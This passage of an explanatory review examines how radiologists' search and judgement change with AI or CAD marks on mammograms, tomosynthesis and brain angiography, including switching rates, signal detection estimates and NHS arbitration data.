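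The type of image probably matters too. The radiologists reading chest X-rays were told to assess only the lungs, and without boxes their median reading times were between four and ten seconds, so a few extra seconds can add a lot of coverage. A mammogram normally consists of four images, and Gommers and colleagues' radiologists already spent almost half a minute on each woman.

The two studies measured coverage differently. Gommers and colleagues counted the area around fixations. Matsumoto and colleagues divided the lungs into small squares and counted every square that the path of the gaze crossed or came close to, including tissue that the eyes only jumped over. People take in very little during these jumps, so a reader who keeps moving between a box and the rest of the lung would gain coverage on this measure without examining more tissue.

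Missing gaze data could also have exaggerated the rise. In the session without boxes, the tracker captured too little gaze data for 22 of Radiologist 1's 96 X-rays and 16 of Radiologist 2's, compared with none and one when the boxes were visible. The researchers excluded those X-rays but kept any recording with more than half of its gaze samples, and gaps in those recordings would shorten the measured path. Missing data cannot be the whole explanation, because Radiologist 3's recordings were nearly complete in both sessions and that reader's coverage still rose.

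Session order is the hardest of these explanations to rule out, because it could affect every comparison in the chest X-ray study. The mammography result is stronger evidence of how AI affects coverage, because it comes from 12 radiologists using a real product and agrees with the experiments by Drew and colleagues and by Klein and colleagues. Gommers told AuntMinnie in 2025 that her group was running further eye-tracking studies to compare showing AI output as soon as an examination opens with showing it only on request. Those studies could isolate the effect of timing.

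### Cancers that the AI left unmarked

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) focused on cases in which the software was wrong. Ten readers from the UK's NHS Breast Screening Programme read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with Lunit's software. The software marked every region scoring at least 10 out of 100, as in the Swedish study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues. The researchers chose the cases so that AI errors would be common. The software failed to mark 14 of the 40 cancers and marked something on the mammograms of 14 of the 20 healthy women.

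On the 14 unmarked cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (ten cancers) without AI to 39% (five or six) with it. The readers also made fewer fixations per second on these mammograms, 0.44 with AI compared with 0.47 without it.

In the commentary *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, breast radiologist Pesapane treats the second result as the cause of the first: "The visual search itself contracted." Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes a journal article by Taib and colleagues as similarly attributing the undetected lesions to reduced search effort and fewer pauses.

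Accounts of the study also differ over where fixations became shorter. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the fall, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds per fixation, in mammograms with unmarked cancers. Taib and colleagues' abstract reports it in healthy women's mammograms that the AI wrongly marked. The passage Hall quotes agrees with the abstract, describing a quicker and more superficial review of false prompts. So the fixation rate is the only evidence that readers searched less when cancers were unmarked.

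That rate fell by only 6%. In a 25-second reading, the median for mammograms without prompts, readers would have made about 11 fixations instead of 12. Pesapane's explanation could still be right, because the missing fixation might have landed on the cancer. But it might equally have been a repeated look at healthy tissue, and the two cannot be distinguished from a rate for the whole case. The rate also does not measure how much of the breast a reader examined, since 11 widely spaced fixations cover more than 12 close together.

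The measure also seems to leave out most of the readers' fixations. People usually make three or four fixations a second, about seven times the 0.47 per second reported in this study. At that rate, fixations of about half a second would account for only a quarter of the reading time. The analysis may have counted only long pauses or only certain parts of the screen. In either case, the measured rate could fall even if readers looked at just as many places.

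A comparison with the Gommers study suggests that whole-case measures can miss real changes, because readers can shift their attention within an image while their overall fixation rate stays the same. According to the passage Hall quotes, Taib and colleagues found no change in fixation behaviour when the AI's suggestion was correct. Gommers and colleagues measured gaze on the lesion itself and found that AI increased it by almost a quarter across all the cancers in their study.

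The results for healthy women suggest that readers may instead have applied a stricter criterion for recall when using AI. On the 14 mammograms with false marks, median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, so readers recalled fewer of these women. If they had followed the marks, they would have recalled more. A stricter criterion would reduce recalls of women with cancer and of healthy women, both of which occurred, even if readers searched as before.

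Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of how much this could explain. If the evidence follows bell curves of equal width, the drop in recalls of healthy women means that readers required about half a standard deviation more evidence in the second round. The same change would lower sensitivity on the unmarked cancers from 71% to about 51%, which accounts for about 20 points of the 32-point drop. The estimate rests on medians from two small groups of cases. It would be too low if the false marks pushed some readers towards recall, hiding part of the change in criterion.

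It would be too high if the readers became more cautious only about the regions that the AI marked, and some of the marks may well have had that effect. AuntMinnie describes a healthy woman's mammogram with three AI marks, two scoring 35 out of 100 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers marked a region for recall without AI, but only two did with it. A score of 35 can reassure a reader who already had doubts about the spot. The Swedish study set its threshold for a positive examination at 40, so it would have counted the AI's false alarm as a correct negative.

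Besides having AI, the second round differed from the first because every reader had seen the same 60 mammograms six weeks earlier and may have become more reluctant to recall patients. Readers also became more reluctant in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, which ran the unaided session first too. But if practice alone explained the change between rounds, gaze should also have changed on the correctly marked cancers, and Taib and colleagues found that it did not. This is a reason to suspect that the AI contributed, although a correct mark could hold a reader's attention and offset the effect of practice.

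The fall from 71% to 39% is strong evidence that readers did worse on the cancers the AI had missed, but it does not establish that they failed to look at them. To test that, researchers could take each cancer a reader reported in the first round and missed in the second, and check whether the reader's gaze entered the region around it both times. If readers did not fixate on most of these cancers in the second round, Pesapane would be right. If they looked at them as long as before, the absence of an AI prompt or a stricter criterion must have changed their judgement.

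Whether readers overlooked the unmarked cancers or saw and dismissed them affects what developers should do. Taib and colleagues recommend that vendors set their thresholds to leave fewer cancers unmarked, because readers can dismiss false marks. They add that the total number of marks should not increase, because readers took a median of 34 seconds on mammograms with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds on those with none. Marking more cancers should help mainly if readers had overlooked them. If readers had seen and dismissed them, low scores on the new marks might only seem to confirm that decision.

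### Marks in stacks of slices

Location marks should help most where readers overlook the most. Wolfe notes that the older eye-tracking data on search errors came from flat images, but a stack of slices gives readers far more to search. Klein and colleagues compared the two kinds of image by having students search simulated breast tomosynthesis scans of 64 slices, and single slices from such scans, for a microcalcification 0.3 mm wide or a mass of about 7 mm. The location marks were boxes, which correctly marked 31 of the 40 lesions in every condition.

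The percentages below are shares of all lesions, first without boxes and then with them. Klein and colleagues counted every missed lesion that a reader had fixated as a recognition error, so the last column includes what other studies would call decision errors.

| | Missed, never looked at | Missed after a look |
|---|---|---|
| Microcalcification in a stack | 19.7% → 7.0% | 8.9% → 3.8% |
| Microcalcification in one slice | 5.6% → 1.7% | 14.7% → 14.2% |
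| Mass in a stack | 7.1% → 3.6% | 18.5% → 17.0% |
| Mass in one slice | 2.8% → 0.9% | 19.4% → 16.0% |

Only the fall in search errors for microcalcifications in stacks was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For microcalcifications, the area under the ROC curve rose by 0.098 in stacks and by a non-significant 0.029 in single slices. For masses, it rose by 0.048 in stacks and 0.076 in single slices, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

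Microcalcifications are hard to see out of the corner of the eye. When the students judged whether a lesion was present at a known location while keeping their gaze 5 degrees away from it, their area under the curve was 0.71 for microcalcifications and 0.86 for masses. They therefore had to look almost directly at a microcalcification to find it. Without boxes, students searching for microcalcifications covered 58% of a single slice but only 14% of a stack.

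The boxes probably worked mainly by showing the students where to look. Klein and colleagues displayed them without scores. Stacks with a microcalcification averaged 5 boxes, and stacks without one averaged 3.9, so most boxes surrounded harmless tissue and a single box was weak evidence of a lesion. The students' false-alarm rate stayed about the same, at 14.6% without boxes and 12.7% with them, so they had not simply become more willing to report a microcalcification.

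The boxes also made the students search less. Average search time for a microcalcification in a stack fell from 43 to 28 seconds, and the students covered 9% of the volume instead of 14%. Klein and colleagues cite earlier work in which inaccurate software increased misses by reducing exploration. Their averages combine the 31 marked microcalcifications with the nine unmarked ones, so the gain on the marked ones could hide extra misses on the unmarked ones.

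Prompts may most help the readers who explore least. Among the 16 students, those who covered less of the stacks when searching without boxes tended to improve more with them (a correlation of −0.53). The correlation weakened to −0.42 under other reasonable assumptions about peripheral vision, and with so few students, a correlation that weak could be due to chance.

Radiologists may benefit less than students did, since they know where lesions tend to appear and what they look like. The single slices were also easier to search than a real mammogram in one respect, because each slice with a lesion passed through the lesion's centre, with no tissue from other depths lying over it. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of searching more slices but does not show how much more AI marks would help in tomosynthesis than in ordinary mammography.

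## How AI advice changes the judgement of a finding in view

A reader who misses an unmarked cancer, as many did in the study by Taib and colleagues, may never have looked at it. Such an oversight is less likely when the AI proposes a category for a mass or outlines a bulge in a blood vessel, because the reader usually has the finding in view and has to judge it. In experiments, readers given wrong advice of this kind make many more mistakes. It is harder to work out how many of those mistakes the advice caused and whether the readers were wrong to trust it.

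### Missing and misplaced marks

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, studied how often readers fail when older computer-aided detection (CAD) software fails. Twenty readers from British breast screening assessed 60 mammograms, 30 of them with cancer. The software had correctly marked ten of the cancers, marked only the wrong places on 11, and marked nothing on nine. The readers recalled so few of the unmarked cancers that the researchers had 19 other readers assess the same mammograms without the software.

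| Share of correct decisions | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly | 90% | 81% |
| Cancers with marks only in the wrong places | 66% | 53% |
| Cancers with no marks | 46% | 21% |
| Healthy women with marks | 87% | 92% |
| Healthy women with no marks | 88% | 94% |

Automation bias may explain only part of the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers. The readers with the software also recalled fewer correctly marked cancers and fewer healthy women. The researchers had not assigned readers to the two groups at random, so the readers with the software may already have been more reluctant to recall anyone. If the evidence follows bell curves of equal width, a criterion stricter by about a third of a standard deviation would produce roughly the differences in the other four rows. It would also lower recalls of the unmarked cancers from 46% to about 33%, leaving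 12 points of the gap unexplained.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a missing mark may have led readers to stop searching early, or reassured them about something ambiguous they had already noticed.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, looked for evidence in the paper forms from a larger trial, in which 50 readers had assessed 180 cases with and without the software. The readers had drawn each feature that concerned them on a diagram and rated how suspicious it was from 1 to 5, so the researchers could count how often readers recorded a feature and how often they rated it 3 or higher, which would probably lead to a recall.

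When the software falsely marked a harmless feature, readers were 12 percentage points more likely to record it but only five points more likely to rate it as suspicious. The false marks apparently made readers consider many more harmless features, most of which they then judged correctly. For cancer features that the software had not correctly marked, recording fell by almost five points and suspicious ratings by almost four. Readers may have overlooked these features, or they may have seen them but left them off the form because the instructions asked only for features that suggested cancer or needed investigation. Alberdi and colleagues conclude that readers apparently used the marks to judge features they had already detected, which is plausible but cannot be confirmed from the forms.

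The forms also showed that readers sometimes recalled women with cancer because of a feature other than the cancer. This accounted for 13.5% of recalls among the less obvious cancers, both with and without the software.

### Wrong categories

Radiologists grade mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS, which determines what happens next. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

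The radiologists gave far fewer correct answers when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced readers answered correctly 79.7% of the time with right suggestions and 19.8% with wrong ones. This 60-point gap does not measure the harm done by wrong suggestions, because the two figures come from different mammograms, and right suggestions probably raised the first figure while wrong ones lowered the second. The reported results include no unaided readings for comparison.

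A simple model gives a rough idea. Suppose that a radiologist adopts the suggestion in a fixed share of readings, *f*, whether it is right or wrong, and otherwise answers independently with accuracy *p*. Then:

- Correct with a right suggestion = *f* + (1 − *f*) · *p*
- Correct with a wrong suggestion = (1 − *f*) · *p*

The difference between them is *f*, and *p* follows from either line. The last three columns are estimates from this model:

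| Radiologists | Correct, right suggestion | Correct, wrong suggestion | Suggestions adopted (*f*) | Unaided accuracy (*p*) | Accuracy lost to wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60% | 49% | 30 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% | 57% | 32 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37% | 72% | 26 points |

On these assumptions, the very experienced radiologists adopted suggestions much less often but lost nearly as much accuracy when the suggestions were wrong, because more of their own answers were correct to begin with. The model assumes that the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were as difficult as the other 28, and that radiologists cannot tell good suggestions from bad ones. The very experienced radiologists probably could to some extent.

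A wrong category doesn't show whether the radiologist had found the cancer, either. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that the team planned to use eye tracking to understand these decisions better. Sánchez places simulated reading experiments like this one among the weaker kinds of evidence, useful for suggesting hypotheses.

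### Counting switches

When readers answer before and after seeing the advice, researchers can calculate two switching rates:

- Harmful switching = right answers that become wrong after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice
- Helpful switching = wrong answers that become right after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

The denominator should include only cases the reader first judged correctly, because a reader who was already wrong cannot be led astray. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) apply this restriction in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, although they tested AI agents, not clinicians. The rate also depends on whether to count cases in which the agent never requested the false finding. One model abandoned three of 15 correct answers (20%), but it had seen the false finding in only eight of those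 cases, which makes the rate 37.5%. Studies of clinicians must likewise decide whether to count cases in which the clinician never opens the AI output.

Researchers then need to subtract the switches that would have happened without the AI advice. In the trial with 50 readers, Alberdi and colleagues found that readers' recall decisions differed between the two sessions about 28% of the time, although the software had no significant effect on average sensitivity or specificity.

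Suppose that readers categorise 100 masses, getting 80 right, and then receive wrong advice on all of them. Afterwards, 34 of their answers match the AI's wrong category. Eight of those answers matched it before the advice appeared, two were wrong in some other way, and 24 had been right. In another 100 readings, also with 80 right first answers, the AI's advice is right. Other readers simply look at the masses again without advice:

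| First answer and advice | Readings | Switched after advice | Switched after a second look alone | Switches due to advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then wrong advice | 80 | 24 (30%) | 4 (5%) | 20 |
| Wrong, then right advice | 20 | 12 (60%) | 2 (10%) | 10 |

A report that readers "followed" the wrong advice in 34% of cases would be accurate, but the advice would have changed only 20 answers in 100 from right to wrong.

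If readers see the advice from the start, they give no first answer that they could later change, so researchers can only estimate the effect of wrong advice by subtracting the unaided error rate from the error rate after wrong advice. With 44% of answers wrong after wrong advice and 20% wrong unaided, the advice accounts for 24 percentage points.

### Categories shifted by one step

In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (2026), Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues reported a study in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, with AI, and with AI plus heatmaps of the areas that influenced its suggestion. The readings took place between March and June 2024. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's suggestions up or down by one BI-RADS-like category. The suggestion appeared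 either before or after the radiologist's own decision.

| Wrong suggestions followed | AI alone | AI with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown before the decision | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Suggestion shown after the decision | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

"Followed" means something different in each row. When the suggestion came first, the researchers tested whether readers adopted it without analysing the image independently, but the final category cannot show whether readers did any analysis. When the suggestion came second, they tested whether readers moved from a correct first impression towards the wrong suggestion.

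The denominators seem to include every reading of a mammogram with a shifted suggestion, because 60 such mammograms and six readers make 360 readings, or 180 for each order. Some of the 65 answers in the top row would then have been the same without AI, since neighbouring categories are easy to confuse. In the bottom row, the denominator would include first answers that were already wrong. Unaided accuracy on the mammograms with unshifted suggestions was 86.2%. If the first answers in the bottom row were equally accurate, about 155 of the 180 were right, and the harmful switching rate was 39%, not 34%.

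Because the radiologists had also read all the mammograms unaided, the researchers could count how often each reader had already chosen the category that the AI later suggested. AuntMinnieEurope does not report that figure. If it was 10%, wrong suggestions shown first would account for 26 of the 36 percentage points.

AuntMinnieEurope proposes an initial unaided reading as one safeguard. The similar percentages in the two rows offer little support for this, but they measure different things, so they don't rule it out. Readers changed their answers much more often than in the study by Fogliato and colleagues, where radiologists who had already answered deferred to the AI in only about 5% of disagreements. Moving a mass by one category may feel like a smaller concession than adding a finding to a report. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants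 who searched before seeing the marks missed fewer cancers overall than those who saw the marks from the start, but missed more of the cancers the software marked correctly (11% compared with 6%).

The heatmaps may have helped readers reject bad suggestions, for example by highlighting an area with nothing suspicious in it. But AuntMinnieEurope describes the three conditions as sequential, with the heatmaps last, so the radiologists were apparently reading each mammogram for the third time, and practice could explain part of the improvement. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The counts for suggestions shown first imply that heatmaps multiplied the odds of following a wrong suggestion by 0.38, whereas the study's statistical model gives 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71).

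Without heatmaps, the two least experienced radiologists followed 41.7% of the wrong suggestions that came first, compared with 30.0% for the two most experienced. With two people in each group, that difference could reflect individual habits as easily as experience.

### False marks on normal blood vessels

An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can burst. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine radiologists read 20 scans of the brain's arteries with and without AI. On ten of the scans, the AI had marked a harmless structure, such as a loop in a vessel. The readers rated each section of artery from 1 (aneurysm certainly absent) to 4 (certainly present) and said what follow-up the patient needed. Every reader rated the same ten structures with and without the false marks, so the study includes the unaided comparison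 missing from the results of Dratsch and colleagues.

Each group in the table had three readers, so every figure is out of 30:

| Readers | Rated "certainly absent", without → with AI | Follow-up scan advised, without → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 → 7 | 10 → 22 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 → 14 | 11 → 12 |
| Very experienced | 19 → 19 | 11 → 9 |

The changes were statistically significant only among the inexperienced readers, who had no more than a year of neuroradiology. Their 30 readings come from only three people judging ten marks, so the evidence is weaker than it appears from the p-values. These three readers also benefited most from the AI, with sensitivity rising from 69% to 100%, or from about 25 to all 36 possible detections. Because they were willing to accept marks, they found 11 more aneurysms but also recommended follow-up for 12 more harmless structures.

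Although the marked structures were visible, the false marks may have changed what readers noticed as well as how they judged it. Most of the ratings that rose had been "certainly absent" without AI. A resident may give that rating because she has examined a vessel loop and recognised it, or because she has never noticed it. In the second case, the mark draws her attention to an odd-looking bulge, which she may find suspicious without deferring to the AI. Researchers could test this by pointing to the same loop with a plain arrow and telling readers that the arrow has no diagnostic meaning. If ratings rise as much with the arrow as with the AI mark, the increase comes from readers noticing the loop, not from deferring to the AI.

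The study also shows why researchers should record the decision and the action separately. Two radiologists said possible legal consequences would make them feel compelled to follow up a finding marked by the AI, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. Their judgement would be correct, but the patient would still have an unnecessary scan.

### When following the AI is reasonable

One could object to calling all of this bias, because readers make mistakes too. A reader who often defers to a usually accurate adviser will sometimes be misled but still do better overall. In the worked example, readers gave ten more correct answers per 100 readings when the advice was right and 20 fewer when it was wrong, so they would do better with the advice than without it whenever the AI was right more than two-thirds of the time.

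The same reasoning applies to a single disagreement. Suppose that there are two possible answers, that the reader is right 80% of the time and the AI 95%, and that they make their errors independently. When they disagree, the chance that the AI is right is:

(0.95 × 0.20) ÷ (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 83%

A reader who knows nothing else should switch. If the AI is right only 70% of the time, the chance falls to 37% and the reader should not. Dratsch and colleagues' supposed AI was right in exactly 70% of the 40 test cases, but the radiologists could not have known this in advance, and the ten practice cases had given them reason to expect better. In the aneurysm study, the researchers showed readers five correct marks beforehand, partly to build trust. In the shifted-category study, they altered the suggestions without telling the radiologists. Readers in all three studies might have been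 using sensible expectations that the researchers had made false.

Alberdi and colleagues make a similar point about missing marks. Their readers knew the software from the earlier trial, where between 8% and 25% of unmarked mammograms showed cancer, depending on the set, but in the new set a third did. Only ten of the 20 readers returned the questionnaire about the new set. Four of the ten thought that the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful. The readers apparently kept relying on the software's earlier record, which did not apply to the new set.

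Automation bias means following the AI against the evidence at hand, and the AI's average accuracy is not enough to decide whether to follow it on a particular image. If a mass is so clear that the reader in the calculation would be right 99% of the time, the chance that the AI is right when it disagrees with her falls from 83% to 16%. A sensible reader therefore defers to the AI only when a finding is ambiguous, while a biased reader also defers when it is clear.

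To tell whether readers are being rational when they switch to the AI's answer, researchers need to vary how clear the evidence is. They could have a separate group judge each finding unaided to measure its difficulty, then give the study's readers wrong advice on both easy and difficult findings. If readers often switched on findings that almost everyone judges correctly unaided, it would be hard to defend their switching as rational. Researchers could also vary the AI's accuracy and tell readers what it is. Readers who switch as often when the AI is 70% accurate as when it is 95% accurate are not weighing its reliability.

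*How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* describes a test of this kind, in which radiologists estimated the probability of cancer when they knew the software's verdict and its error rates. They took the false-alarm rate into account when the verdict was positive, but not when it was negative. This difference has some justification, because with a sensitivity of 90%, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% cuts the evidential weight of a positive verdict to a quarter but weakens a negative verdict very little. However, the paper reports that radiologists gave the false-alarm rate too much weight.

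The consequences of an error also matter. The aneurysm study assumes a prevalence of 2%, a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5% for AI in practice. About one positive result in ten would then be a real aneurysm. (The paper gives one in nine, which appears to be the ratio of true to false positives.) A radiologist would therefore be wrong to conclude from a mark that an aneurysm is probably present, but may still reasonably order a harmless follow-up scan, knowing that the mark is probably false, if a missed aneurysm could kill the patient.

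### Whether the reader saw the finding

The reply to the objection works only if the evidence was in view, so to show bias, researchers also have to show that the reader detected the finding. Alberdi and colleagues in 2004, Dratsch and colleagues, and the shifted-category study did not establish this. In the aneurysm study, readers had to inspect the marks first, so they almost certainly saw the marked structures when reading with AI, but it is not known how many they had noticed without it.

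An experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* provides better evidence. Participants were more likely to call a cancer a benign mass when the software had given an incorrect cue. They must have found a mass to give that answer, so the cue seems to have affected their judgement after detection. The same laboratory saw this effect in some of its other experiments but not all.

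In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents who changed a category after seeing AI output explained why. Their answers were split fairly evenly among having overlooked a finding, trusting the AI more than their first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. If the residents' accounts are accurate, a substantial share of the category changes began with detecting a missed finding, even though the AI was offering a judgement. But residents may find it easier to admit to overlooking something than to deferring to software, and the AI's highlight may have made a finding they had already dismissed seem new.

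In a more direct test, researchers would circle the finding for every reader, with or without AI advice, and ask for a description before any category appears. Suppose a reader records a mass with an irregular, spiky edge, a typical sign of cancer, and puts it in a suspicious category. The AI then suggests a benign category, and she accepts it even though she has detected the mass and recorded evidence against the advice. If readers with AI advice switch to a benign category more often than readers who only take a second look, and do so even when the AI is known to be unreliable, neither a failure of detection nor sensible trust can explain the difference.

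## Correct AI flags that readers overrule

Breast screening sometimes comes close to such a test by accident. AI software draws a box around part of a mammogram, two readers look at it and decide not to recall the woman, and she turns out to have cancer in that spot. The box marked where to look, so the readers probably did not overlook the spot. They also went against the AI, so automation bias cannot explain the miss. Outside an eye-tracking laboratory, this is the clearest sign that readers saw a cancer and misjudged it.

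It is still not proof, because readers may dismiss a box after a glance, without registering what is inside it. The box may surround harmless tissue while the cancer is somewhere else, or the cancer may not be visible yet. The readers also need to have seen the AI output. In *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, radiologists who could choose whether to use fracture software missed 57 fractures that the software had detected. Some of them may never have checked the software's output, and so would not have overruled it.

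### Older marks, mostly false and mostly rejected

In a study by Freer and Ulissey, radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks that early CAD software made. According to Nover and colleagues, the number of cancers found in that study still rose by 19.5% with the software, while the recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%.

Rejecting a mark is a mistake only if the mark is correct, so a high rejection rate is not a sign of poor judgement when most marks are false. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) used software that made an average of 2.5 false marks per woman. If four of 1,000 women have cancer, such software would make about 2,500 false marks and only a few correct ones, and a good reader would reject more than 99% of all marks.

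Eight readers in that study assessed about 10,000 sets of mammograms from 1996, first unaided and then with the marks. The women included 315 who had cancer at the time or developed it later. The software had marked the cancer in 119 of them, and the readers chose to recall 97 but not the other 22. Two experienced radiologists had accepted a mark as correct only if the mammogram showed at least minimal signs of cancer there, so signs were visible in all 22 cases, at least to someone who knew where the cancer was.

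The software drew larger marks around areas it rated as more suspicious, and Gilbert and colleagues tested whether mark size was related to readers' decisions. For cancers that appeared as masses, readers recalled 49 of 52 women with large marks and 17 of 24 with small ones. For cancers that appeared only as calcifications, size made no clear difference. Readers also recalled healthy women more often when marks on masses were large (10%) than when they were small (5%). These results don't show that large marks persuade readers, because the software gives its highest scores to the most obvious masses, which readers would recall anyway. To measure persuasion, researchers would have to show the same mass with a large mark to some readers and with a small mark to others.

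In another experiment, with 300 cases, eight radiologists dismissed a much larger share of correct marks, 70%, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists prove hasty in dismissing breast CAD*. They were twice as likely to reject a correct mark when the cancer was visible in two views but the software had marked it in only one. The published paper, *Clinically missed cancer* (Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver, 2012), examined cancers that radiologists had missed in practice, whereas the original screening had found 80 of the 119 cancers in Gilbert and colleagues' study. That difference probably explains much of the gap between 70% and 18%.

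Radiologists may also get into the habit of rejecting marks as they use the software. Health Imaging's *AJR* quotes the researchers' estimate that a radiologist who recognises only a third of the correct marks might read several thousand mammograms before finding the software useful. Less experienced radiologists ignored fewer correct marks. In a later British trial, a single reader using CAD ignored 16 correctly marked cancers among 201. AuntMinnie's *Why are correct CAD marks ignored?* reports that the researchers found no obvious pattern in which cancers were ignored.

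### Arbitration with AI as the second reader

Newer software marks far fewer harmless spots. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested a Google system that placed an average of 0.12 false boxes per healthy woman, about a twentieth of the rate in Gilbert and colleagues' study. They studied what happens if AI replaces the second of two readers but people still handle arbitration, in which further readers settle disagreements.

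The researchers selected 50,000 women from two NHS screening centres in London and could use the mammograms of 45,602. In the human arm, they used the two readers' original decisions. In the AI arm, they kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with the AI's. One centre sends only disagreements to arbitration, while the other sends every woman either reader wants to recall. Applying these rules produced 8,732 arbitrations, 3,449 in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm.

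Twenty-two readers arbitrated in pairs. Each pair first viewed the woman's mammograms and any from her previous screening. They then saw the first reader's notes, along with either the second reader's notes or the AI's boxes, which had no scores. If they decided to recall her, they drew a box around the area that concerned them. The mammograms were years old, so no decision affected anyone's care.

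The NHS screens women every three years, and the researchers counted every cancer that came to light within 39 months. Screen-detected cancers are those that the programme found at the time. Interval cancers came to light between screenings, and next-round cancers at the following screening. The counts below are calculated from percentages in the paper. They show how many women at least one of the two readings flagged, and how many the process recalled after arbitration:

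| | Total | Human arm, flagged → recalled | AI arm, flagged → recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancers | 352 | 352 → 326 | 349 → 325 |
| Interval cancers | 136 | 21 → 8 | 44 → 12 |
| Next-round cancers | 235 | 30 → 13 | 80 → 19 |
| Healthy women | 44,879 | about 3,900 → 1,600 | about 5,300 → 1,400 |

Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 70 more women with cancer than the human arm. After arbitration, it recalled only nine more women with cancer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But arbitration also raised the AI arm's specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%.

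In the AI arm, arbitration overruled correct flags on 117 cancers. The AI had flagged 93 of these: 13 screen-detected, 28 interval and 52 next-round cancers. Only the first human reader had flagged the other 24.

The pairs overruled the AI on about 4% of the cancers it flagged that the original programme had detected at screening. They overruled about 80 of its 105 flags (76%) for interval and next-round cancers, and 2,307 of its 3,124 flags (74%) for healthy women. Once the AI had flagged a woman, the pairs were therefore no more likely to recall her if she had a cancer that was found only later than if she was healthy.

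In *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK*, a post on Google's blog, Matias and Shetty (2026) write that specialists "occasionally overruled AI-detected cancers" and call for research to build specialists' trust in AI. "Occasionally" is fair for 93 cases among thousands of arbitrations, but not for three-quarters of the later cancers that the AI flagged. More trust alone would not solve the problem, because readers who accepted more flags of every kind would also recall more healthy women. Readers would also need a better way to tell which flags are right.

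### Where the AI had put its boxes

A recall counted as correct if the woman had cancer, wherever the AI had put its boxes. Experts who took no part in the arbitration had outlined the cancer for 84 of the 93 women, so Warren and colleagues could compare the locations:

| What the AI had boxed | Women |
|---|---|
| Only the cancer | 24 |
| The cancer and other areas | 20 |
| One of several cancers | 4 |
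| Only the wrong place | 36 |

In each of the 36 cases in the bottom row, the pair was right to reject the box, because the tissue inside it contained no cancer. If they had accepted it, the clinic would have begun by examining the wrong spot, and might or might not have found the cancer elsewhere. The pair did fail to flag that cancer, but it had no box on it, so this was like any other miss. They may have overlooked the cancer or dismissed it, or it may not have been visible.

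Some of these correct recalls must be coincidences. The AI put at least one box on the mammograms of 7% of healthy women. At that rate, it would have flagged about 26 of the 371 women with interval or next-round cancers even if it could not detect their cancers. When Warren and colleagues required the box to be on the cancer, the AI's sensitivity fell from 27% to 16% for interval cancers and from 29% to 15% for next-round cancers.

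The other 48 cases are better candidates for decision errors, because the AI had boxed a cancer. But there were often false boxes alongside the correct one. Women with cancer whose AI flags the pairs overruled had an average of 1.27 false boxes each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. A pair that has just rejected two obviously false boxes may give less thought to the third. The pairs marked locations only when they recalled a woman, so there is no record of how they judged the box on the cancer.

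The cancer may also have been too faint to recognise. At least 35 of the 48 cases were interval or next-round cancers, since only 13 of all 93 were screen-detected. For these, the experts worked back from the later diagnosis and outlined the place where the cancer would have been. Gilbert and colleagues, by contrast, required at least minimal signs on the earlier mammogram. A correct box in the NHS study could therefore surround an early cancer, or normal tissue in which a cancer later grew. The experts also graded each lesion from very subtle to obvious, so counting the 48 cases by grade would help to separate these possibilities.

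The 13 screen-detected cancers are the strongest evidence of misjudgement, because the original programme had recalled these women and found their cancers, but the AI may have drawn its box in the wrong place in some cases. Arbitration also lost cancers when no AI was involved. In the human arm, it lost 26 screen-detected cancers, two more than in the AI arm.

### Why readers reject a flag

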